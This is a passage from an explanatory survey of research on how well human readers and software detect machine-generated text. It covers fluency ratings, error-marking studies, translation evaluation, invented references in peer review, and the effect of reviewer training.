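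The documents and the software were different, which may account for some of this. In the notes to their published code for *Fake Document Infilling (FDI)* (2022), Hu and colleagues describe their WE-FORGE as a reproduction. It sorted words into 100 clusters, whereas Abdibayev and colleagues used 1,000. With fewer and larger clusters, a noun is more likely to share one with words that are only loosely related, so a swap is more likely to look odd.

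Abdibayev and colleagues also designed WE-FORGE for technical documents, not news, and expected the document's author to check each suggested swap and choose a better one where necessary. An author would surely have rejected a swap that produced "President Joe Trump". The 88% figure therefore applies to one automatic version of noun swapping, and a better version might have weakened the contrast with GPT-2.

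The earlier test also gives limited evidence on whether detection requires expertise. The graduate students made 8 more correct first choices per 100 than the crowd workers, but they also spent nearly 20 minutes on each set of 13 documents, compared with the crowd workers' 12 minutes. Knowledge, effort or chance could explain the difference. On chemistry patents, ten crowd workers made 100 first choices, of which only 12 were correct. They chose a WE-FORGE fake 53 times and a FORGE fake 35 times, although each set contained six of each.

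### Decoys since 2022

More recent decoy projects imitate whole computer systems as well as documents, and their evaluation methods vary. For *SBASH* (2025), nine people with computing backgrounds spent five minutes using a command line simulated by a small Llama model and rated its realism from 1 to 5. One participant remarked that its slowness could reveal it as a decoy, which a rating of the text alone would miss. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Defense of the Clones*, used a language model to fill copies of web applications with invented personal data and asked participants to tell the invented data from the real.

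*Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) compares five recent open-weight models as sources of decoy material, mainly by how much computation and delay they add for the defender. The models scored almost the same on a plausibility label, but the evaluation included no human reviewers. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger claim of realism would require a blind study with people.

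## What does a fluency rating measure, and what does it miss?

A fluency rating records a reader's overall impression of the wording, but a reader can detect a fake from a single detail that may be unrelated to the wording. Hu's reviewers could therefore rate two kinds of fake almost equally fluent and still catch one far more often than the other. Many readers also assume that the smoother of two texts is the human one, when it is more often machine-generated.

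### How models become fluent

A language model learns by reducing a penalty on its predictions. Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020), in *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*, give the standard formula:

penalty = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t in a training text, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given the preceding tokens. A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the penalty, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6.

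Training gives a language model much more practice at wording than at consistency, because almost every token it predicts depends on grammar and normal phrasing, but only a few could contradict something earlier in the text. Suppose an article says that a bridge opened in 1932 and repeats the year 300 words later. A model that favours the wrong year the second time is penalised on only one or two tokens out of several hundred, and any year would fit the grammar. The model can use everything earlier in the text, and current models do this far better than GPT-2 did.

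### One noticed clue can be enough

Suppose that a machine-generated text contains *k* clues to its origin, such as a contradiction, an odd claim or a word that models overuse. A reader notices each clue with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of missing them all is (1 − q)^k, so the chance of noticing at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

| Clues in the text | Each noticed 10% of the time | Each noticed 30% of the time |
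|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |

Two generated texts with three clues each can therefore be equally fluent but differ greatly in how likely they are to fool a reader. "President Joe Trump" is as grammatical as a sentence that names the wrong chemist, but far more people will notice the error. If human texts contained no clues, and readers answered "human" unless they noticed one, the 66% and 27% in the table would give accuracies of 83% and 64% on an equal mix of human and generated texts.

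Even a clue in the wording that a model wrote the text may hardly affect the fluency rating. If a reader gave nine sentences a 5 and the tenth a 1, the average would be 4.6. Readers don't literally average their impressions of sentences, but Hu's scale allowed a few typos even in its top grade.

The model also predicts that longer texts are easier to catch, because they can contain more clues. Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, with university students who had first gone through ten examples as a group. The students read the first 16 tokens of a passage and guessed whether a human or a machine wrote it, then saw twice as much and guessed again, until they had read 192 tokens. Their accuracy rose with length and reached 71.4%. On the shortest excerpts, most mistakes were machine texts judged to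 be human, as one would expect if readers had not yet found a clue. On longer excerpts, mistakes were more evenly split between machine texts judged human and human texts judged machine-written.

In practice, clues are not independent, and this lowers the chance of detection. If half of all readers notice each clue 60% of the time and the other half never notice any, the average for each clue is still 30%, but only 47% of readers will find at least one of three. Human texts also contain features that readers mistake for signs of machine writing. If readers react to these as often as they notice real clues, their accuracy falls to chance.

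### Similar fluency, different coherence

*Progressive Generation of Long Text with Pretrained Language Models* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared four systems that wrote long news articles. Two were BART and GPT-2, language models that the researchers had trained further on 1,000 CNN articles. The other two planned each article first. One started from a summary, and the other, the researchers' own system, started from a list of important words and filled it out in stages. Three university students rated 50 articles from each system on five-point scales and marked whether each sentence fitted what came before it.

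| | Fluency | Coherence | Sentences that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 4.59 | 2.95 | 70% |
| GPT-2 | 4.42 | 3.41 | 75% |
| Summary first | 4.39 | 3.37 | 76% |
| Important words first | 4.46 | 3.83 | 86% |

The most fluent system was also the least coherent. Fluency hardly distinguished the systems, with scores varying by 0.20 points, compared with 0.88 for coherence. The study reports no margins of error, so even the order of the fluency scores could be due to chance.

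In a 20-sentence article, about six of BART's sentences would not fit, compared with about three from the system that started with important words. If a reader had a 10% chance of noticing each misfit, the chance of noticing at least one would be 47% for BART and 27% for the other system. Tan and colleagues did not ask anyone to detect machine text, so these figures only illustrate how much a fluency score could leave out.

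Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared ratings of human and machine stories. They took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a user, and had GPT-2 write a story for each prompt. No story was longer than 150 words. Crowd workers and three English teachers rated the stories on the same scales, from 1 to 5, without knowing that a machine had written any of them.

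| | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories only (three groups) | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories only | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side: human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, side by side: GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
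| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Workers who saw only one kind of story gave GPT-2's stories about the same scores as human-written ones. The teachers clearly preferred the human stories, though they scored GPT-2 slightly higher on grammar. Their expertise helped only on questions about something other than fluency. Workers who rated a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side showed the same pattern as the teachers.

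The teachers rated all the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, so they might have become stricter in between. But if they had, the grammar scores would probably have fallen too, and those stayed level.

Careful reading probably explains some of the difference between the two groups. The teachers spent 70 seconds on each human-written story and 87 seconds on each GPT-2 story, because they kept trying to work out what the author had meant. The workers spent less time on GPT-2 stories than on human-written ones, 92 seconds compared with 135. Across the experiments, about 42% of the workers' ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. The teachers also said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, whereas most workers rated only one or two.

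Researchers nevertheless measured fluency or grammar more often than any other quality. Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020. Crowd workers judged fluency or grammar in 19 of them and coherence in only nine.

### Fakes that read better than the originals

In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), Adelani, Mai and colleagues had 80 volunteers rate the fluency of real and fake product reviews from 1 to 5. The volunteers also tried to pick the real review from a set of four, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The fakes came from the smallest GPT-2, with and without further training on reviews, and from an older model, an mLSTM, with and without a setting that fixed whether the review was positive or negative.

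| | Amazon: fluency | Amazon: real review found | Yelp: fluency | Yelp: real review found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 2.95 | – | 3.49 | – |
| GPT-2 | 3.06 | 29.1% | 2.70 | 20.8% |
| GPT-2, trained on reviews | 3.23 | 25.9% | 3.30 | 28.3% |
| mLSTM | 3.21 | 25.4% | 3.04 | 34.6% |
| mLSTM, fixed sentiment | 3.47 | 29.1% | 2.88 | 26.7% |

All four kinds of fake Amazon review scored higher for fluency than the real ones. On Yelp the real reviews scored highest, but this hardly helped people identify them. Their largest lead, 0.79 points over plain GPT-2, coincided with the lowest detection score in the table. If the 1,025 choices were spread evenly across the eight comparisons, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so only the 34.6% differs clearly from guessing. With that many comparisons, even this difference could be due to chance.

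Shoppers' mistakes may have lowered the scores of the real reviews. One real review that the researchers quote contains the misspellings "angery" and "chothes". Volunteers also saw only the first three sentences of each review, so a fake had little chance to contradict itself or drift off topic.

### Readers take smooth writing for human writing

In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), the 254 Czech readers who judged pairs of short passages also said which passage in each pair was easier to read. They found the human passage easier in about 30% of pairs, but they tended to assume that a person had written the more readable one.

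This assumption led them to many wrong answers. Among readers who got no feedback, the odds of a right answer were nearly eight times as high when they found the human passage easier to read than when they found the machine's easier. Given their overall accuracy of 55%, this implies they were right roughly 85% of the time in the first case and 43% in the second. Readers who learned the right answer after each pair relied on the assumption less.

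In this experiment, a reader who always named the harder-to-read passage as the human one would have been right about 70% of the time, but most people treated ease of reading as a sign of human writing. The rule may not work as well elsewhere, because the human passages came from a collection that includes transcribed speech and internet posts, which can be hard to follow. The researchers also set GPT-4o to pick the most probable token every time, which tends to produce plain, repetitive text. For example, in one machine passage from *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, the earlier version of the paper, a mushroom expert begins one sentence after another with "I love".

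Without feedback, people who agreed more strongly that AI writes grammatically were more often right about whether a person or an AI wrote a passage.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, found the same mistake in judgments of online profiles. Their 4,600 participants were close to chance at telling which profiles were machine-written, so the researchers asked another 1,300 people to mark profiles that were repetitive, nonsensical or ungrammatical, without asking them to guess who wrote each one. The last column shows what share of the marked profiles would be machine-written if half of all the profiles were.

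| Marked as | Machine profiles | Human profiles | Marked profiles that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 12.7% | 7.1% | 64% |
| Nonsensical | 13.6% | 9.6% | 59% |
| Ungrammatical | 14.8% | 19.6% | 43% |

Participants treated repetition, nonsense and bad grammar as signs that a machine had written a profile. Repetition and nonsense were more common in machine profiles, but bad grammar was more common in human ones. Participants also took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of a machine, although these too were more common in human profiles. Profiles that mentioned family or used "I" seemed human to participants, but machine profiles did both just as often.

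The researchers then tried calling a profile machine-written if at least one of its two or three readers had marked it as repetitive or nonsensical. This rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for participants who answered the question directly. The clue model gives nearly the same figure for the rule, about 58%, if the marks were independent and no reader marked a profile as both. Readers could therefore see useful clues in the profiles, but their false clues cancelled out most of the benefit.

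Participants judged profiles predictably enough that Jakesch and colleagues could train software to predict which machine-written profiles people would take for human. They showed the profiles most likely to pass to new participants, who judged 65.7% of them to be human-written, compared with only 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

Clark and colleagues sorted 150 comments from readers who had judged GPT-3's texts, and the results suggest why such habits persist. About 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, style and layout, and 25% concerned content. Readers mentioned spelling, grammar or punctuation in 45 comments, but cited them as evidence of both human and machine authorship. One wrote, "Usually AI has terrible grammer and messes up."

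Judging a text by its form can be reasonable. Russell's five experienced readers also judged mainly by form, but they knew which writing habits are typical of models.

### Wording that fools people can help software

The rule for choosing each token affects which clues a text contains. Ippolito and colleagues compared three such rules, all with GPT-2. Pure sampling picks from the whole vocabulary, in proportion to each token's probability. Nucleus sampling picks from the most probable tokens that together make up 96% of the total probability. Top-k sampling, with *k* set to 40, picks from the 40 most probable tokens.

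The table gives the accuracy, on passages of 192 tokens, of the students, a detector built on the language model BERT, and a detector that only counts words.

| | Students | BERT detector | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 71% | 79% | 59% |
| Nucleus sampling | 77% | 81% | 60% |
| Top-k sampling | 64% | 88% | 79% |

Text generated with top-k sampling was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for software. Occasional unlikely words produce the odd phrases and contradictions that people notice, and top-k removes most of these words. The text then contains too many common words, which a program can easily count but readers don't. Each of the students' figures is based on only about 80 judgments of machine text, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The software results are more precise because they come from thousands of test passages.

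Making text smoother can therefore make it easier for software to detect. A fluency rating would not show this, since the raters are people. But software also misses plenty of fluent text. Jawahar and colleagues read 100 machine-written Amazon reviews that a strong detector had mistaken for human writing and judged 73 of them very fluent. Of those, 27 were very short, with a median of 24 words, which leaves little room for clues.

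### Variety doesn't show in a single text

A program that always produced the same good sentence, copied from its training data, would earn excellent fluency ratings, because nothing in the sentence would reveal that the program could write no other. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, devised a score called HUSE to measure both quality and variety.

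The score is based on an ideal judge who makes as few mistakes as possible in telling human sentences from machine ones. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this judge needs to know only how probable each sentence is in human writing and how probable it is as output from the model. The judge answers "human" when the first probability is larger. The researchers can compute the second from the model, but nobody knows the first, so they ask 20 crowd workers how typical the sentence is and average their answers. In a test on Reddit comments, these averages closely tracked how often each sentence occurred, with a correlation of 0.92.

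A simple program then plots every sentence by the two numbers and guesses its origin from the 16 sentences nearest to it:

HUSE = 2 × the program's error rate, using both numbers

HUSE-Q = 2 × its error rate, using the typicality ratings alone

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

A HUSE of 1 means the program does no better than guessing, and 0 means it is always right. HUSE-Q measures quality as raters see it. HUSE-D measures variety, and falls when the model's probabilities help the program identify machine-written sentences that it would miss using the ratings alone.

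The researchers tested a model that writes news headlines at two temperatures. Before the model chooses a token, each token's probability is raised to the power 1/*t*, where *t* is the temperature. If one token is twice as probable as another, a temperature of 0.7 makes it 2.7 times as probable, so the output becomes more predictable and uniform.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
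| HUSE-Q (quality) | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| HUSE-D (variety) | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| HUSE (both) | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy using ratings alone | 71% | 54% |
| Accuracy using ratings and model probabilities | 74% | 87% |

The lower temperature made the machine headlines almost impossible to tell from human ones using the ratings alone, but much easier to tell apart when the model's probabilities were added. For a story about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, raters gave the human and machine headlines the same score, 4.3. But the human headline, about a shake-up, included the phrase "front office", which the model would almost never have produced there.

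HUSE requires access to the model's probabilities, which ordinary readers never see. Readers can notice a lack of variety only by reading many texts from the same source, as one of Russell's readers did after seeing how many articles quoted someone named Emily or Sarah.

### Very low fluency does expose a fake

Fluency ratings are useful for detecting badly garbled text. Hu's reviewers gave random edits by far the lowest fluency ratings and identified the original 91% of the time. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested a model that wrote the last sentence of short stories. Its HUSE-Q was only 0.15, meaning that typicality ratings alone were enough to identify the source of about 92% of the sentences.

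A moderately low rating is much weaker evidence that a model wrote the text. Adelani's volunteers rated plain GPT-2's Yelp reviews well below the real ones but still could not pick out which were real. Human writers also make mistakes, so the kind of mistake matters more than the number. A hurried shopper might type "angery", but few people would write the headline Hashimoto's model produced at temperature 1, in which a pair of vaccines "were effective against go-it-alone study says".

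## Which errors does fluent writing hide, and who finds them?

Readers who are good at recognising machine text may still miss its mistakes. Only 7% of the explanations from the five experienced readers in Russell's study mentioned factual errors. Finding an error can take memory, calculation, a search or knowledge of the field.

### Six kinds of error that read smoothly

All the invented examples below are grammatical and natural.

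| Error | Example | What the reader must do |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | "The Danube froze as far upstream as Prague." Prague is on a different river. | Know the fact or look it up |
| Invented source | "Hargreave and Lund (2019) found the same in Danish harbours." There is no such study. | Look it up |
| Contradiction between distant sentences | In the first paragraph, a clinic has no overnight beds. In the ninth, its patients "usually stay two nights". | Remember the first statement, or reread |
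| Wrong arithmetic | "Sales rose from 40,000 to 50,000, an increase of 20%." The increase is 25%. | Calculate |
| Drift from the topic | An article on whether to close a town library ends with a history of printing. | Compare each part with the original question |
| Wrong technical term | "In the civil case, the judge found the company guilty." The right word is "liable". | Know the field |

A careful reader can find the contradiction, the wrong percentage and the drift from the text alone, but needs outside knowledge to find the false fact, the invented study and the wrong legal term. A reader without that knowledge has to decide what to look up, and the wording doesn't help, because "Hargreave and Lund (2019)" looks just like a real reference. Checking 30 names, dates and figures at a minute each would take half an hour, several times as long as Russell's readers spent on a whole article.

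### What trained readers marked in news stories

In response to Clark's finding that crowd workers could not tell GPT-3's writing from people's, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to look for errors instead. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* describes their method, called Scarecrow. Each worker read the opening sentence of a news article from January 2020 and a paragraph that continued it, without knowing whether a person or one of four models had written the paragraph. The workers highlighted the shortest stretch of text that contained each problem, gave it one of ten labels, rated its severity from 1 to 3 and explained what was wrong.

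The workers had more preparation than most reviewers in this field. Each received $40 to complete a training course and test, and only those who scored at least 90 out of 100 went on to the main task, which paid $3.50 a paragraph. Ten workers read each of the 1,308 paragraphs, producing nearly 42,000 marks in total.

The models are now old. They are two sizes of GPT-2, GPT-3, and Grover, which was the same size as the larger GPT-2 but was trained on news. The last column of the table shows the average share of the words to which nine readers gave a label that a tenth reader labeled the same way.

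| Label | What readers marked | As models grew | Found by a tenth reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and usage | Missing, extra or wrong words | Fell, then levelled off | 4% |
| Off-prompt | Text that strays from the opening sentence or contradicts it | Fell, then levelled off | 31% |
| Redundant | Repeated words or ideas | Rose | 35% |
| Self-contradiction | Statements that conflict with each other | Rose | 9% |
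| Incoherent | Text that is confusing for some other reason | Fell | 15% |
| Bad math | Wrong sums or conversions | Fell, then levelled off | 14% |
| Encyclopedic | Facts the reader knew to be wrong | Fell | 3% |
| Commonsense | Things that make no sense in the everyday world | Fell | 2% |
| Needs Google | Claims the reader would have to look up | Highest in human text | 20% |
| Technical jargon | Terms that need expertise | Highest in human text | 12% |

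Larger models made fewer mistakes about facts and everyday life, such as "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau", but GPT-3 was no better at arithmetic than the models before it. Larger models also contradicted themselves more, because the smallest GPT-2 was too incoherent to make a clear point and then reverse it. GPT-3's repetitions were harder to identify because it restated one idea in several ways over a longer stretch of text, whereas the small model repeated words.

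Readers agreed far more about repetition and drift, which anyone can see, than about false facts. Of the words that one reader marked as repetitive, 88% got the same label from at least one of the other nine readers. For false facts, the figure was 22%. Some of that gap comes from the labels, since one reader might call a mistake "encyclopedic" and another "commonsense". But the encyclopedic label was for facts that a reader already knew to be wrong, and people know different things, so whether anyone catches a false fact depends heavily on who reads it.

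Readers also marked problems that weren't there. Counting every label, they averaged 4.6 marks on each of the smallest model's paragraphs, 3.0 on GPT-3's and 2.9 on those written by people. The last two averages are a poor guide to how close GPT-3 came to the journalists, because many of the marks on human text were "needs Google", which meant only that the reader couldn't confirm a claim.

Readers marked about as many errors in GPT-3's text as in human writing when the model always picked the most probable token, with a penalty on tokens it had already used. Without the penalty, they marked more errors in GPT-3's text than in the larger GPT-2's. One of the researchers then rechecked 80 error marks on the GPT-3 paragraphs written with the penalty and 80 on the human ones, leaving aside stray advertisements and links. Dou and colleagues estimate that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were real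 errors, compared with 9% on the human text. Since both had similar numbers of marks, GPT-3 would have made about five real errors for every one in the human text. The check rests on one person's judgment, but it suggests that readers who are told to look for errors in good writing will report some that aren't real.

### Confident wording hides false facts

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a text's tone changes how many errors people report. They had five chatbot-style models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. For each response, they told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, told it to sound authoritative and persuasive, or gave no instruction about tone. Crowd workers, who saw the request but not the instruction about tone, checked each response for several kinds of error. The researchers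 checked a smaller set themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Tone | Factual errors, workers | Factual errors, researchers | Misstated the request, workers | Misstated the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The workers reported factual errors about a third as often in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones, although the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive responses. The researchers found errors at 11 times the workers' rate in assertive text and at less than twice their rate in cautious text. These figures exclude refusals, which were much more common with the cautious instruction.

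The researchers' percentages correspond to 6 of 48 cautious responses and 14 of 57 assertive ones. Chance could explain the difference in samples that small, so the study doesn't establish that a confident tone makes a model less accurate. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious responses tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The samples are large enough, however, to show that workers missed most of the errors in assertive text. The low end of the margin of error for the researchers' rate in that text is about 14%, six times the rate the workers reported.

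Workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They received £0.60 for each pair of responses and typically earned more than £13 an hour, so they spent under three minutes on a pair. That is enough time to form an impression of both responses and look up perhaps one or two claims.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that workers may judge accuracy by general impression instead of checking it. They reported more factual errors in a response when the researchers paired it with the wrong request, although the mismatch makes a response irrelevant and can't change whether its statements are true. Overall quality scores also obscured factual errors. A refusal to answer lowered a response's score much more than a factual error did, and responses that sounded more assertive tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68).

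### What translators saw in whole documents

Machine translation researchers have also had to ask whether ratings of fluent text were missing its errors. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's quality scores for machine and human translations. A Chinese-to-English system met that standard when bilingual crowd workers scored its sentences one at a time.

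In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to compare the same system's translations with human ones, either as single sentences or as whole articles, which averaged eight sentences. Some translators could see the Chinese source and judged accuracy, while others saw only the English and judged how good it was. The table shows how often they preferred the human version, leaving out ties.

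| | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the Chinese meaning | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Better English | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

Even professionals found no clear difference in accuracy between human and machine translations of single sentences, but they preferred the human translations once they could read whole articles. In one article, a human translator called a new app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The system translated each sentence separately, so it couldn't keep the name consistent, and raters who saw only one sentence at a time couldn't notice the inconsistency.

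Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark every error in ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, with the whole document in view. A translation usually lost five points for a major error and one for a minor error. For English to German, the best human translation lost an average of 0.75 points per segment (roughly a sentence), and the best machine translation lost 2.02. In both language pairs, every human translation ranked above every machine translation. The year before, crowd workers in an official evaluation had ranked one of the Chinese–English human translations last of nine.

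Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals also rated the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6, both with the document in view. For English to German, the crowd workers' averages ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Even with the context, then, the crowd workers distinguished less between the translations than the professionals did. The most serious errors were mainly about meaning. By the published percentages, accuracy errors made up about 83% of major errors in the German translations and 77% in the English ones.

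Machine translation has improved a lot since then. In Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, professionals who saw whole documents put the human translation in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat the human translation in 10. The human translators were also professionals, but Kocmi and colleagues caution that their work may have contained errors.

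Reviewers who see a whole document may still not record its inconsistencies. For *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) built Korean documents by stitching together passages from different translation systems, so names and levels of politeness could change between passages. Ten professional translators marked errors and scored each passage out of 100. The stitched documents averaged 86.9 and the coherent ones 86.1, a difference too small to matter.

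Readers could see inconsistencies in a translation when asked about them. Three people were asked which passage in each of 102 matching pairs read like the work of a single translator, and they chose correctly 87.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the scoring form gave translators nowhere to record what they had noticed. Kocmi's evaluation used the same kind of form for all but two language pairs, so it may have missed some of the machines' inconsistencies. A reviewer who is asked only for errors in each passage may likewise leave out a contradiction between the first paragraph and the ninth.

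### Invented references that passed expert review

Invented references are a good test of expert review because anyone can check whether a paper exists. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, searched 4,841 of the accepted papers for references it couldn't trace, and its staff then checked each of those references by hand. The 100 that remained came from 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, and three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

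Reviewers who knew language models well also missed invented references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every paper from three major language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. More than 100 of these EMNLP papers had passed review for the main conference or its companion volume, and the other EMNLP papers came from workshops.

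These counts show that reviewers missed invented references, but not how often, because the counts leave out any paper the conference rejected after a reviewer spotted one. They also don't show whether the reviewers checked the references. Someone judging a paper's method and results may never look up the fortieth item in its reference list.

The people who find these errors often have knowledge that most readers lack. According to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholar Sarah S. Richardson in March about an invented citation to Richardson's work. Richardson could recognise it as false without looking anything up, but few other readers could have.

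### How common are invented references now?

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a check of about 125 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. In an interview with Lin Zichen (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), Topaz said that invented references had risen from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. In the worst paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented, and all 18 were on the right subject and credited to real experts. At the time of the check, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected or retracted.

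Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found far more invented references. The audit covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online archives, and gives a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. If the estimate covers only the audited papers, it implies at least 588 invented references per 10,000 papers, ten times Topaz's highest figure. Yin included fields besides biomedicine, as well as preprints, which authors can post before journal review. The two teams may also have distinguished invented references from garbled ones differently. Both found a sharp rise after language models came into wide use, and this shared finding is safer to rely on than either total.

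Neither study gives an error rate for a particular model, which would require knowing how many references each model wrote and how many the authors removed before publication. Topaz said that biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so even the count for early 2026 mostly reflects tools from 2025. A search for missing papers would also not catch a model that cites a real paper but misreports what it found.

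### Does an error show that a machine wrote the text?

An error is evidence of machine authorship only if machines make that kind of error more often than people do. Suppose a reader finds a factual error in 20 of every 100 machine-generated texts and in 10 of every 100 human ones. If half of all texts come from machines, a text with an error has a 67% chance of being machine-generated. If only one text in ten comes from a machine, the chance falls to 18%.

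People make factual errors too. Hosking's workers reported them in 8.3% of the human-written texts that came with the study's source material, a higher rate than for any of the four models in that experiment. This is weak evidence that the models were more accurate, because the workers missed many errors elsewhere. Some errors are more typical of people than of machines. In the Chinese–English translations that Freitag and colleagues studied, human translators lost about four times as many points as machines for adding things that were not in the original.

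An invented reference is stronger evidence of language model use than most errors are. Topaz explained that careless authors used to get a page number wrong or misreport a finding, but the paper they cited was real. However, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which examined papers on computing education, found that most suspicious-looking references were ordinary slips, acceptable variants or mismatches in database records. Only 30 were invented, and they appeared in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. At one 2026 conference, 2.3% of papers contained an invented reference.

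Confirming that a text contains an invented detail still doesn't show who wrote the rest. Topaz began the study after using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. The chatbot added an invented reference, which Topaz missed when checking the references and the journal's editor later questioned. A reviewer who took that reference as proof that a machine had written the commentary would have been wrong.

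Results that the authors never measured are just as ambiguous. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 30 papers with leftover placeholders, 20 of them submissions to ICLR 2027, another machine-learning conference. In one, a note describes the figures as "simulated placeholder results" that the authors should replace with real ones. A chatbot might have written that note, but so might a student drafting the paper before the experiments were finished. Shah says the notes don't establish whether AI was involved.

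The absence of errors is even weaker evidence of who wrote a text. In the example with 20 errors per 100 machine-generated texts and 10 per 100 human texts, if half the texts are machine-generated, one in which the reader finds no error still has a 47% chance of being machine-generated. A reviewer who flags only texts with errors will take every accurate machine-generated text for human writing.

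## Can training, feedback, panels or software make reviewers more accurate?

Telling reviewers after each judgment whether they were right improves their accuracy, while a few minutes of instruction beforehand does little. A panel helps only if its members are usually right and tend to make different mistakes. The best software now beats most readers on text that a model wrote from a simple prompt, but it misses generated text more often when the text imitates a particular author.

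### A few minutes of training

After untrained crowd workers scored 50% at telling GPT-3's text from human writing, Clark and colleagues trained 1,170 new workers and tested them on the same stories, news articles and recipes. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. A second group guessed the source of three practice texts and saw the answer and a short explanation after each. A third group saw each practice text beside one from the other source, written from the same prompt, and had to pick the machine-written one. Everyone then judged five texts.

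The table shows results averaged across the three kinds of text. The share of human texts wrongly flagged is calculated assuming an even mix of human and machine texts.

| Training | Pay | Accuracy | Machine texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Instructions | $1.25 | 52% | 39% | 35% | 49% |
| Worked examples | $1.75 | 55% | 50% | 39% | 65% |
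| Paired comparisons | $2.25 | 53% | 50% | 45% | 53% |

Only the worked examples produced a statistically significant gain in overall accuracy. The gain wasn't significant for any single kind of text, but each kind had only a third of the data, so the separate results don't show that the training failed. Accuracy on stories rose by nearly nine percentage points, to 57%. On news, the share of machine-written articles that readers caught rose by eight points, but the share of human-written articles they wrongly flagged rose by seven, so they had mostly become more suspicious.

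The examples also changed what readers paid attention to. In samples of 150 comments, the share of reasons about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form fell from 47% to 33%. Readers also became more confident, giving "definitely" answers 14 percentage points more often, but their accuracy rose by only five points, which is worrying if they might accuse a student.

Longer training may do more. Ippolito and colleagues tested university students who had first gone through ten examples as a group. The students reached 71% accuracy on GPT-2's longest excerpts, while crowd workers performed at about chance on the same task, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). When crowd workers voted "definitely", they chose "human" over 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the students. Students and crowd workers differ in other ways too, so the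 examples may not explain the whole gap.

### Feedback after every judgment

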